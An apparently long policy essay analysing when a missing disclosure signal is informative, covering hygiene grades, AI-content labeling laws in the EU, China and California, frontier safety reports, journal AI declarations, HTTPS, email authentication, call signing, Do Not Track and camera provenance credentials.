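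In 1998, Los Angeles County began to issue restaurants hygiene grades of A, B or C for display in the window. The best-known study of a disclosure mandate, Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

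The last result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. They also found the same "effect" in other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading. Their criticism concerns the health benefit and leaves open whether customers paid attention to the grades.

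Los Angeles County also lets us compare compulsory and voluntary display, because each city decided whether restaurants had to put up the card. Jin and Leslie found that scores rose under both. Customers who are used to seeing a card in nearly every window may notice when one is missing, even where no law requires one.

The United Kingdom allows a cleaner comparison of mandatory and voluntary display. Inspectors in England, Wales and Northern Ireland rate food businesses from 0 to 5 and give each a sticker. Wales has required businesses to display the sticker since November 2013, while in England display is voluntary. Audits for the Food Standards Agency have found stickers at roughly nine in ten Welsh businesses and two thirds of English ones. In England, businesses with low ratings are less likely to display them.

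A diner can infer more from a missing sticker in Wales than in England. If 5% of businesses had a poor rating and none of them displayed it, they would make up about 15% of the businesses without a sticker in England and about half of those in Wales. These shares are upper limits, since some Welsh businesses with poor ratings presumably obey the law and display them.

The Welsh penalty is modest, usually a fixed fine of £200, but an official can see a missing sticker from the street. Diners in England and Wales can also look up any rating online. With an unlabeled AI image, an official can't tell by looking that a label is missing, and a viewer can't look up what the label should be.

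### When does it pay to comply?

The simplest account of compliance compares the cost of the label with the expected punishment. Let L be what a creator loses by labeling, d the chance that someone detects an undeclared use of AI, and P the penalty. The creator labels only if

L < d × P

If a label reduces a post's revenue by 10% and the platform catches 30% of undeclared AI posts, the penalty has to exceed a third of the post's original revenue to make labeling more profitable than not labeling. If the platform catches only 14%, the share of test posts that Instagram labeled in March, the penalty has to exceed 71% of it.

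The condition slightly overstates the necessary penalty when a platform that detects AI also adds the label, since the creator then bears the cost of the label anyway. The condition becomes L < d × (L + P), and the penalty in the first example only has to exceed 23% of revenue. Trust tends to fall more after exposure than after voluntary disclosure, which lowers the necessary penalty further.

Deceivers have much more to lose from a label than ordinary creators do. A fake news photograph may be worthless once labeled, so L is the whole value of the post. At 30% detection, the penalty has to exceed 2.3 times that value to make labeling worthwhile, even if the platform labels the posts it catches. If a penalty is just large enough to persuade most ordinary creators to label, many deceivers will still not label, as in the earlier example where deceivers opted out.

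### When does a platform want a mandate?

So far the penalty has been fixed, but platforms choose their own. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a platform that takes a share of creators' revenue and decides whether to require AI labels and how heavily to punish silence. Each creator can make an item by hand, use AI and say so, or use AI and conceal it. The payoffs are:

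- by hand: (1 − r) − c
- AI, disclosed: (1 − r) × f × v − δc
- AI, concealed: (1 − r) × [β(f × k × v − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

Here r is the platform's commission, c is the cost of making the item by hand and δ is the fraction of that cost that remains with AI. AI content has quality v, where human work has quality 1. The share of an item's value to the audience that survives an AI label is f, which varies from creator to creator. The platform detects concealed AI with probability β. It then charges a penalty p, and the audience marks the item down by a further factor k for the concealment.

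Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with a detection rate of 60%, a k of 0.8, a commission of 30% and a hand-production cost of 0.5. At these values and with no penalty, AI users label their work only if it keeps at least 77% of its value when labelled, so those with more sceptical audiences conceal their use of AI.

Suppose also that AI halves production costs and that its output is worth 1.2 times human work. Without a mandate, 77% of creators use AI. The detector misses 40% of their items, so an unlabeled item has a 58% chance of being AI-made. With a mandate, the penalty that maximizes the platform's profit is about a quarter of the revenue from a human-made item. At that penalty, 46% of creators use AI and all of them label it, so every unlabeled item is human-made even though the detector still misses 40% of AI-made items.

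On the same figures, a mandate raises the platform's profit only when AI quality is between 0.64 and about 1.36. Below that range, no creator uses AI, so the rule changes nothing. Above it, labels put audiences off content that would have earned the platform a good commission. Cost savings also have to be moderate. At a quality of 1.3, a mandate raises profit if AI halves production costs, but not if it cuts them by a tenth or by nine tenths.

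Under a mandate, the platform's best penalty rises until AI quality reaches 1.3, stays level while some creators conceal their AI use, and drops to zero at about 1.9. By that point all creators use AI, so every unlabeled item is AI-made. Wu and colleagues find that a mandate always reduces creators' total profit, which helps explain why creators would resist one that suits the platform.

Several assumptions limit how well the model applies to real feeds. If the detector flags human-made work by mistake, the creator can clear it through a free and infallible appeal. Every creator wants revenue, so the model leaves out propagandists and fraudsters, whom a loss of advertising income would hardly deter. Viewers also infer nothing from a missing label, and they value an undetected AI item at its full quality whatever share of unlabeled items is human-made. If viewers grew wary of unlabeled items,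 concealing AI would be less profitable and a smaller penalty would be enough.

The model is a reason to doubt that platforms will keep enforcing their own labeling rules as AI content improves. A law that binds the platform could set the penalty in advance.

### The laws in force and pending

Five sets of rules bear most directly on the signals discussed here:

| Rule | Applies from | Who has to act | Maximum penalty |
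|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marks from older tools | Providers of AI tools; professional users who publish deepfakes or certain texts | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China's labeling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms and users | Depends on other Chinese laws |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, with later dates for platforms and cameras | Makers of AI tools with over a million monthly users | $5,000 per violation per day |
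| California's frontier safety law (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

#### The European Union

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide generative tools must put hidden, machine-readable marks in the output. People and organisations that use the tools professionally must visibly label deepfakes, meaning realistic content that would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed its substance and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. A hidden mark does not satisfy the duty to show a label.

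An AI image can reach a viewer unlabeled without anyone breaking these rules. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) names private individuals who post deepfakes on social media as an example of people with no duty to label them. The company that made the tool still has to mark the file, but platforms that merely carry other people's content have no duties under Article 50. The Commission strongly encourages these platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, and the EU's separate law on online services might apply to a platform that ignored every mark.

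Open models leave another gap. Article 50's marking duty applies to AI systems, such as an image generator with an interface, even if they are open source. But a developer who publishes only the underlying model has no duty to build marking into it, although the Commission encourages this. Someone could download such a model, run it at home and post an unmarked picture for fun, perhaps without anyone breaching Article 50.

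Foreign companies have to comply if people use their tools' output in the EU, but use they could not have foreseen does not by itself bring them under the rules. A picture made with an obscure foreign tool and passed from one messaging app to another may therefore lawfully have no mark.

The law also exempts standard editing, source code and very short strings of text. Bonk (2026) reported in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* that OpenAI's EU watermark would extend to code, which is more than the Commission's reading of the law requires. A missing watermark in a program is therefore not a sign of a breach, whichever company's AI wrote it. Content made before 2 August 2026 doesn't need a label either, except for AI text on public matters published after that date.

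A missing label is now most informative when the publisher is a business and the content is plainly a deepfake. An unlabeled advertisement with an AI-generated version of a real celebrity breaks the rules, but the brand, which is all a viewer sees, may not be responsible. The Commission does not count a company as a user of AI if it only commissions an advertisement and leaves the production choices to an agency. Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, cites an Austrian industry guide under which the labeling duty also usually falls on the agency.

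Rijo also describes a setting in Google's advertising software that lets advertisers declare that an ad is synthetic, declare that it is not, or leave the field unset. Once they have answered, they cannot return it to unset. Google can therefore distinguish an advertiser who denied using AI from one who never answered, but viewers cannot, because the panel that explains how an ad was made appears only when the ad contains AI material.

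Article 50 also requires AI agents that deal with people, for example by making a booking or negotiating a purchase, to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. The rule does not cover exchanges between machines if their results are not meant to reach a person. An agent that silently loads a shop's web page may therefore not have to disclose anything, and an unsigned request remains as ambiguous as before.

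National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine for large companies is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so a small company with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. If labeling would cost that company a tenth of its sales, a single fine would not make labeling worthwhile, even if detection were certain.

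Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which asks providers to mark their output in several layers, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. Organisations that have not signed are not in breach, but they have to show compliance some other way, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information. This is a sensible way to treat silence when its meaning is uncertain, since the authorities ask more questions without presuming guilt.

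The code is only months old, and the duty to mark output from older tools began three days before this was written. Indicator's audits predate both, so they don't measure Article 50's effect on coverage.

#### China

China's measures, which four government agencies issued in March 2025, require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Unlike Article 50, they also give duties to platforms, which must check the metadata of uploaded files and show a label if they find a declaration of AI origin. If the metadata has no such declaration but the user declares the use of AI, the platform labels the item as possibly AI-generated. If it finds neither declaration but detects other traces of AI, it labels the item as suspected AI-generated content.

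These grades let a platform tell viewers how strong its evidence is. An unlabeled post on a platform that follows the rules has passed three checks, so the missing label should be more informative than one on a European feed. But the third check can only be as good as the platform's detector, and the measures let an AI service supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labeling. The service must then keep a record for at least six months. The hidden label stays in the file, but a screenshot would not include it. A foreign tool that does not serve the Chinese public adds neither a visible nor a hidden label.

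A viewer would need to know how often platforms miss AI content under these rules. An audit like Indicator's, run on Chinese platforms, would measure that, but an official count of removed posts would not.

#### California's labeling law

The California AI Transparency Act applies to generative tools with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free detector for content made with their tools. They must also withdraw the licence of anyone who modifies a generative tool so that it can no longer add the hidden disclosure. The law does not cover text.

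For now the Act does little for someone scrolling through a feed, because the visible label is optional and platforms do not have to display the hidden one. From January 2027, amendments made in October 2025 will require large platforms to detect provenance data that meets a recognised standard, let users see it and stop knowingly removing it. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones will have to give users the option to record where a picture came from.

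The platform duty closes two of the gaps described earlier, marks lost during upload and marks that a platform never shows. The camera duty would eventually give genuine photographs an assurance label, but older cameras would take decades to disappear. Even after 2028, a missing camera credential may mean that the photographer switched the option off.

#### Safety reports from frontier developers

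California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

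A large developer that released a frontier model with no report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now break the law. Anyone could see that the report was missing, so d in the compliance condition is close to 1. The fine is small, at most 0.2% of revenue for a company above the threshold. If a developer expected a bad safety summary to cost it more than a million dollars in sales, the fine alone would not be enough to make it publish, so the law relies on developers not wanting to be seen breaking it.

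Silence within a published report is harder to interpret. The required risk assessments concern catastrophes, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, so a report with no results on child safety, bias or ordinary reliability can comply fully. A developer may also redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal as far as those concerns allow. That description resembles the "withheld" entry in the previous section, but with a legal penalty for false statements about catastrophic risk.

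Models that a company uses only internally are even less visible. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public does not see them. Similarly, under the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models, much of the documentation goes to the EU's AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model. A customer who finds none of these documents online can't tell whether the developer broke the law or complied in private.

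As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. It allows 72 hours for reporting a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days, and it assigns a new state office to oversee developers. Under both laws, a missing report is as uninformative as before if the developer is a small company or a university, or if the model is open and was trained below the threshold, as most models on Hugging Face were.

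### Journals that require authors to declare AI use

Many scientific journals mandate disclosure of AI use, but hardly anyone can check whether papers comply. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had adopted a policy on AI, most often one requiring disclosure. They estimated from the language of 5.2 million papers that the use of AI writing tools had grown rapidly, with no significant difference between journals with and without a policy. They also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, or 0.1%, declared AI use.

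If a fifth of those authors used AI in ways they should have declared, about 0.5% of that fifth complied. A reader who saw no declaration would put the chance of undeclared AI use at 19.9% instead of 20%. So the mandate has made a missing declaration barely more informative than it would be if no journal asked for one.

The American Association for Cancer Research did better by making disclosure a condition of submission, but still not well. *Nature* reported in 2025 that the association had run a detector on manuscripts submitted to its journals and found probable AI-written text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024. Fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their use of AI. If 25% of the authors who used AI disclosed it, the chance that an author who disclosed nothing had used AI would fall from 23% to 18%.

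The two rates measure different things. He and Bu counted declarations in published papers, including papers by authors who never used AI, while the cancer researchers' association compared what authors told it with what its detector found. A question on a submission form is also harder to overlook than a policy on a journal's website.

Some undisclosed AI use is allowed. Springer Nature, for example, does not ask authors to declare AI help with copy-editing, and a detector that flags polished sentences cannot show whether the author also used AI for other work. Both rates may therefore understate how many authors followed the rules as written.

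Authors have an incentive to declare AI use only if the expected penalty for silence exceeds the loss from declaring. Suppose that declaring reduces a paper's value to its author by 5%, because reviewers think less of the work, and that editors catch 1% of those who say nothing. The penalty would have to exceed five times the paper's value, so rejecting or retracting the paper would not be enough. Editors could try to catch more undeclared use, but this would lead to more false accusations of misconduct. Editors could also reduce the loss from declaring, for instance by hiding the declaration from reviewers until they have judged the paper.

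## Can defaults and gatekeepers make silence count?

Browsers, mail providers and phone companies handle signals on their way from sender to receiver, so they can act as gatekeepers and penalise a missing one. A browser can detect whether each page it loads came over an encrypted connection, whereas a journal editor can rarely tell that an author has left out a declaration. Software makers can also make a signal more common by having their products send it unless the user turns it off. Four older signals show how well these methods work: web encryption, email authentication, caller-ID signing and the Do Not Track browser setting.

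### Web encryption

HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, stops other people on the network from reading or altering a page. For years browsers showed a padlock on HTTPS pages and left users to notice when it was missing.

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested whether people notice missing security indicators. They gave 67 customers of one bank a series of online banking tasks, while software made the login page look increasingly unsafe, first by removing the padlock and the "https" in the address bar. After that first change, all 63 participants whose responses the researchers could verify still typed their passwords, including 27 who were using their own accounts.

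Next, the software removed the picture that each customer had chosen and that the bank told them to look for before logging in. It showed a notice instead, saying that the feature was being upgraded. An attacker who removes a signal could give a similar innocent explanation. Of the 25 people using their own accounts at this stage, 23 still logged in.

Finally, a full-page warning advised them not to continue. Only 8 of 22 people using their own accounts went past it. Far more people responded to this warning about a missing signal than to the missing signal itself. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone saw the three clues in the same order and may have grown suspicious by the end. The bank's customers may also have ignored the missing padlock because they expected to rely on the picture.

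Google's browser, Chrome, later switched from marking secure pages to marking insecure ones. It began with unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card details, where a mistake could harm users most. It then added unencrypted pages where people typed in any data, and all unencrypted pages in its private browsing mode. In February, Google (2018) announced that Chrome would mark every unencrypted page "Not secure" from July. At the time of the announcement, HTTPS protected over 68% of Chrome traffic on Android and Windows. By the time the change arrived, the share on Android was 76%, up from 42% less than two years earlier, according to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*.

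Counting websites instead of traffic gives a much lower figure. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Millions of websites using HTTP may be labelled "Not Secure"* cites research finding that only 43% of the top million sites used HTTPS by default. Google could penalise the rest without disrupting most browsing because the busiest sites had already switched. Site owners could also get the certificate that HTTPS requires from Let's Encrypt, a free service.

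Google then removed the word "Secure" from encrypted pages, so that eventually only insecure pages would carry a mark. It dropped the padlock in 2023, after its research found that only 11% of participants knew exactly what the icon meant.

Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that HTTPS carried 30–45% of Chrome page loads in 2015 and 95–99% by about 2020. The "Not secure" warning probably helped, but much of the rise came before it, and free certificates arrived in the same years. Growth then stalled, and in October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people can overlook the "Not secure" badge, which appears only after the connection has exposed their data.

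Few people would see the stronger warning often by then. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one a week, partly because Chrome doesn't keep warning about sites a person visits regularly. Chrome also doesn't show the warning for private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because their owners can't easily get a certificate. Without those addresses, HTTPS carried from about 97% to more than 99% of page loads, depending on the operating system.

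### Email

Anyone can put any sender's address on an email, so mail systems use three checks. SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain, such as a company's web address. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message. DMARC checks that the visible sender matches the domain that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the domain's owner say how to handle mail that fails.

Adoption was slow. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) checked the top million domains in 2017. Of those that received mail, 53.8% had an SPF record and 5.4% a DMARC record. Legitimate mail also failed the checks. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) gives the example of a student who forwards university mail to Gmail. The message arrives from the university's server, which isn't on the original sender's list, so SPF fails. Mailing lists often alter messages, which breaks their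 DKIM signatures.

In 2022 Gmail started with a weak rule that required some form of authentication on all mail. The number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). From February 2024 Gmail required anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to its accounts to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Yahoo brought in similar rules.

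Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's results from the stricter rule. Users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed best security practices. Valimail sells email authentication, but the figures are Google's. The fall in unauthenticated mail may partly reflect messages that Gmail rejected, so the increase in compliant senders is better evidence that the rule changed senders' behaviour.

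Gmail tightened enforcement in November 2025 and now delays bulk mail that fails its requirements, rejects it, or sends it to the spam folder. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists permanent rejection codes for failing SPF or DKIM, but only a temporary one for having no record for DMARC, the signal that spread most slowly. The sender can see from each code what went wrong. The rules also exempt forwarded mail and mailing lists from the check that sender and domain match, which they would often fail through no fault of the sender.

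Spammers can authenticate their mail too, so Gmail doesn't take a valid signature as evidence of good behaviour. It also tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Authentication makes this possible by letting Gmail attribute complaints to a particular domain.

### Phone calls

Robocall scammers often display a false number. The United States tried to stop this with a signing system called STIR/SHAKEN, which large phone companies have had to use since June 2021. The caller's phone company attaches a signed record to the call, with a grade of A, B or C based on how much the company knows about the customer and their right to use the number. The receiving company checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

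The system works only on networks that use internet technology, so a call loses its signature when it passes through an older circuit. According to statistics cited in *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), phone companies signed nearly 70% of outgoing internet calls, but only 15–24% of calls reached the receiving network with a valid signature. The two figures may not cover the same calls, but the gap suggests that most signatures were lost on the way.

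Coverage has since improved. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) reports that 42.3% of calls arrived signed that month. By August the share was 54.8%, the highest the company had seen, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its figures come from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* points to weaknesses in how smaller carriers sign calls.

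Suppose that 3% of calls are robocalls and that no robocaller ever signs. If 20% of honest calls arrive signed, an unsigned call has a less than 4% chance of being a robocall. That chance rises to 6% if 55% of honest calls arrive signed, and to 17% if 85% do. A phone company that blocked every unsigned call would therefore block mostly honest calls at any of these signing rates.

Robocallers do sign calls, so the real figures are even lower. In August, TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-grade calls, 3.8% of B-grade calls and 7.8% of C-grade calls as robocalls. The ten companies with the highest robocall rates gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. Each company grades its own customers, so the grade's reliability depends on the company.

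Because unsigned calls are so common, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) puts pressure on phone companies instead of individual calls. Each company must file its plan for preventing robocalls in a public database, and other companies must refuse calls from any company not listed there. The FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, including eight in November 2026 for ignoring requests to trace illegal calls, according to *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026). A missing database entry is easier to interpret than a missing signature, because old circuits can erase a call's signature but not a company's entry.

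Removing companies doesn't always keep them out. STI-GA (2026), the body that sets policy for the signing system, reports that the FCC ordered the removal of over 2,000 entries in December 2024, but only seven companies had lost the right to sign as a result by the end of 2025. Some companies had a second entry under another name, and others quickly filed again.

Rules that closed off excuses worked better. After the FCC stopped companies from relying on someone else's certificate, more than 550 joined the system in 2025, five times as many as the year before. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) proposes to end an exemption for companies that say they can't get permission to sign calls. FCC staff examined 338 claims to the exemption and believe none properly explained why it applied. But the law still exempts the parts of a network that run on older technology, so many unsigned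 calls will have an innocent cause.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a line that a browser could add to each request to tell websites whether the user objected to being tracked across the web. A value of 1 meant that the user objected, and 0 meant that the user agreed to tracking. If the line was missing, the user had expressed no preference. Mozilla introduced the setting in Firefox in 2011 and reported in 2012 that about 9% of desktop Firefox users had turned it on.

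That year Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that the signal would then show Microsoft's choice and not the user's. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade body, said that companies need not honour a signal set by a browser maker, and Yahoo said it would ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Roy Fielding, an editor of the draft standard, added a setting to the widely used Apache web server that made the server discard that signal too.

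The objection served the advertisers' interests, but it was partly right. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 users object to tracking. If the signal is off by default and only 90 objectors turn it on, everyone who sends it objects. If it is on by default, and 10 objectors and 40 other users turn it off, only 62% of those who send it object, barely more than the 60% of all users who do. A missing signal is then more informative than a present one, because 80% of users who turned it off don't mind tracking.

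Microsoft dropped the default in 2015. The signal also failed because few sites honoured it from any browser and no law required them to. The standards group closed in 2019, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

A successor, Global Privacy Control, has legal force in several US states. Under Colorado's rules, whether a browser can send the signal by default depends on how the user got the browser. One that comes with the device can't, but one that people install because it promises to opt them out can, since choosing it shows what they want.

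### When did the penalties begin?

The table shows how common each signal was when a gatekeeper first penalised its absence, or how common it became without a penalty.

| Signal | How common it was | What happened when it was missing | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | 76% of Chrome traffic on Android in July 2018 | "Not secure" badge | About 97% to over 99% on public sites; Chrome asks permission first |
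| Email authentication | SPF on 54% of leading mail domains in 2017, DMARC on 5% | From 2024, Gmail penalised bulk senders | Gmail delays or rejects mail that fails SPF or DKIM |
| Signed phone calls | 55% of calls in August 2026 | No automatic penalty for the call | FCC removes phone companies from its database |
| Do Not Track | About 9% of Firefox desktop users in 2012 | No penalty | Abandoned |

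The email figures count domains, and the share of messages was probably higher because large senders tend to authenticate. The web is therefore the only case with clear thresholds. Chrome introduced a badge that users could ignore when around three quarters of traffic used HTTPS, and an interruption they couldn't ignore when nearly all of it did. This matches the earlier arithmetic, in which a less disruptive response to a missing signal is justified at lower coverage.

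Chrome's "Not secure" warning is true of every page loaded without HTTPS, however honest its owner, because the lack of encryption is itself the danger. Most AI gatekeepers don't have this advantage. If a platform put "Not authentic" on every photograph without a credential, it would often be wrong. "No origin information" would always be true, but viewers might still take it as an accusation.

### AI tools that mark everything

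Marking everything by default doesn't make an AI mark less accurate, because the mark reports how a picture was made, which the tool can record without asking the user. Do Not Track was different because it reported what a person wanted, which only that person could know. OpenAI already marks ChatGPT images by default, and EU law now requires most generative tools to do the same.

Unlike a voluntary declaration, an automatic mark isn't evidence of the creator's honesty, but it exposes deceivers who don't think to remove it.

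Of the 1,000 posts in the earlier feed, 700 are real, 270 are harmless AI posts and 30 are deceptive AI posts. If labels are voluntary and appear on a fifth of the harmless AI posts and none of the deceptive ones, an unlabeled post has a 3.2% chance of being deceptive, slightly above the 3.0% for all posts. If tools instead add marks by default, and viewers see labels on 90% of the harmless AI posts and half of the deceptive ones, that chance falls to 2.0%. The chance that an unlabeled post is AI-made falls from 26% to 6%.

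When AI images are marked by default, a missing mark is informative only if removing it takes some effort. When Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, became public in 2022, its code added an invisible watermark, but anyone running the code could delete the line that did this. Google controls its generators and can enforce a stronger default. In November 2025 it removed the visible mark from images made by subscribers to its most expensive plan, but kept the hidden SynthID watermark in them.

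### Phones that sign every photograph

Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, attaches a Content Credential to every picture taken with its camera app. Samsung's Galaxy S25, released earlier that year, added credentials to AI-generated pictures. A viewer could expect a credential on any Pixel 10 photograph, but an ordinary Galaxy S25 photograph would have none. Without a credential, though, the viewer can't tell which phone took the picture, so they can't use this difference.

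Google's announcement cited the implied truth effect as a reason for signing everything. Google wanted viewers to distinguish media with proof of how it was made from media without it, rather than AI media from everything else. This padlock approach will leave most genuine photographs without proof for years.

California's law will require new cameras and phones sold from 2028 to add hidden provenance data by default, with an option to turn it off. Suppose every new phone did so from that year and people replaced a quarter of all phones annually. After five years, 76% of pictures would be signed, which matches the share of Chrome's Android traffic that was encrypted when Chrome began marking every unencrypted page. Reaching 99% would take about 16 years. If platforms lost one credential in five, viewers would never see credentials on more than 80% of pictures.

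Even 76% coverage would be too low for a badge on unsigned pictures to work as a warning about AI. On a feed with 700 genuine photographs and 300 AI images without camera credentials, the badge would appear on all the AI images and 168 genuine photographs, so more than a third of the marked pictures would be genuine. At 98% coverage, only 14 genuine photographs would have it. If a platform introduced the badge when 5% of genuine photographs were signed, it would appear on 965 of the 1,000 images, and viewers would soon learn to ignore it.

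Some unsigned pictures will always have a good explanation. IPTC advises publishers to strip credentials to protect sources, and a photographer at a protest may turn them off for the same reason. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates of its Z6III cameras after a user got one of the cameras to sign a picture it hadn't taken. As a result, honest owners lost the ability to prove where their photographs came from.

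### Rules for the busiest senders

Agents can sign by default without the problem that ended Do Not Track, because a signature identifies an operator, not a user's preference. Cloud agents are the easiest to change, since their operator can add signing once for all users, as Google has begun to do. But even if every agent signed, websites couldn't penalise a missing signature across all their traffic, because people's browsers don't sign.

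Gmail solved a similar problem by limiting its strictest rules to senders of 5,000 messages a day, who could reasonably be expected to set up authentication. A website could likewise ask for a signature only from visitors that request pages faster than a person could. Suppose 90 of its 100 fastest visitors are honest agents, 80% of which sign, and the other 10 are abusive and never sign. An unsigned visitor in this group then has a 36% chance of being abusive, compared with about 4% for an unsigned request in the earlier example. The protocol already allows a website to ask for a signature, and the request would also show honest operators what to fix, as Gmail's error codes do.

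Such a rule would need a gatekeeper that many operators care about. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, comes closest. Since July 2025 it has asked each new customer whether to let AI crawlers in. Unlike Microsoft's default, the answer shows what the site's owner wants.

Model-sharing sites could use the same approach. If Hugging Face flagged every model without a card, it would flag about a third of its uploads but almost none of its most downloaded models. Since a card needn't report any safety tests, users would learn more from a rule that asked developers of popular models for a test result or a reason for not having one.

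### What the older signals had

A browser and a web server set up HTTPS for each connection, so the browser always knows whether the connection is encrypted. Image credentials are more like the signatures on phone calls, because they have to stay intact while passing through systems run by different companies. After five years of legal pressure, only about 55% of calls in the United States are signed, even though phone companies are far fewer and easier to regulate than the apps, websites and editing programs that handle images.

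Engineers have proposed similar repairs for both. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) discusses sending a call's signed record over the internet while the call crosses an old circuit. C2PA plans to keep a copy of each credential in an online repository. In both cases, receiving companies have to look for the copy, so a missing signal stays ambiguous until most of them do.

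Chrome had about 60% of the browser market in 2018, and site owners who ignored its warning risked losing visitors. No platform has that much influence over pictures. If Instagram penalised unsigned photographs, their owners could post them on TikTok, and a camera maker would have little reason to change its products for one app. For AI marks, the mandates in the EU, China and California partly make up for the lack of a dominant platform, but they cover different tools and platforms.

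Costs also differ between these systems. Let's Encrypt made certificates free just as Chrome began to penalise sites without them, and mail senders can publish SPF and DMARC records without buying a certificate. Phone companies paid between $450 and $97,500 in 2026 to take part in call signing, and a news publisher may pay a few thousand dollars a year for a C2PA certificate. An agent's operator can create a key for free, but has no equally cheap way to persuade websites to trust it.

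Senders of AI signals also rarely find out when one goes missing. A photographer whose credential disappears during an upload gets no error message, and the picture looks the same.
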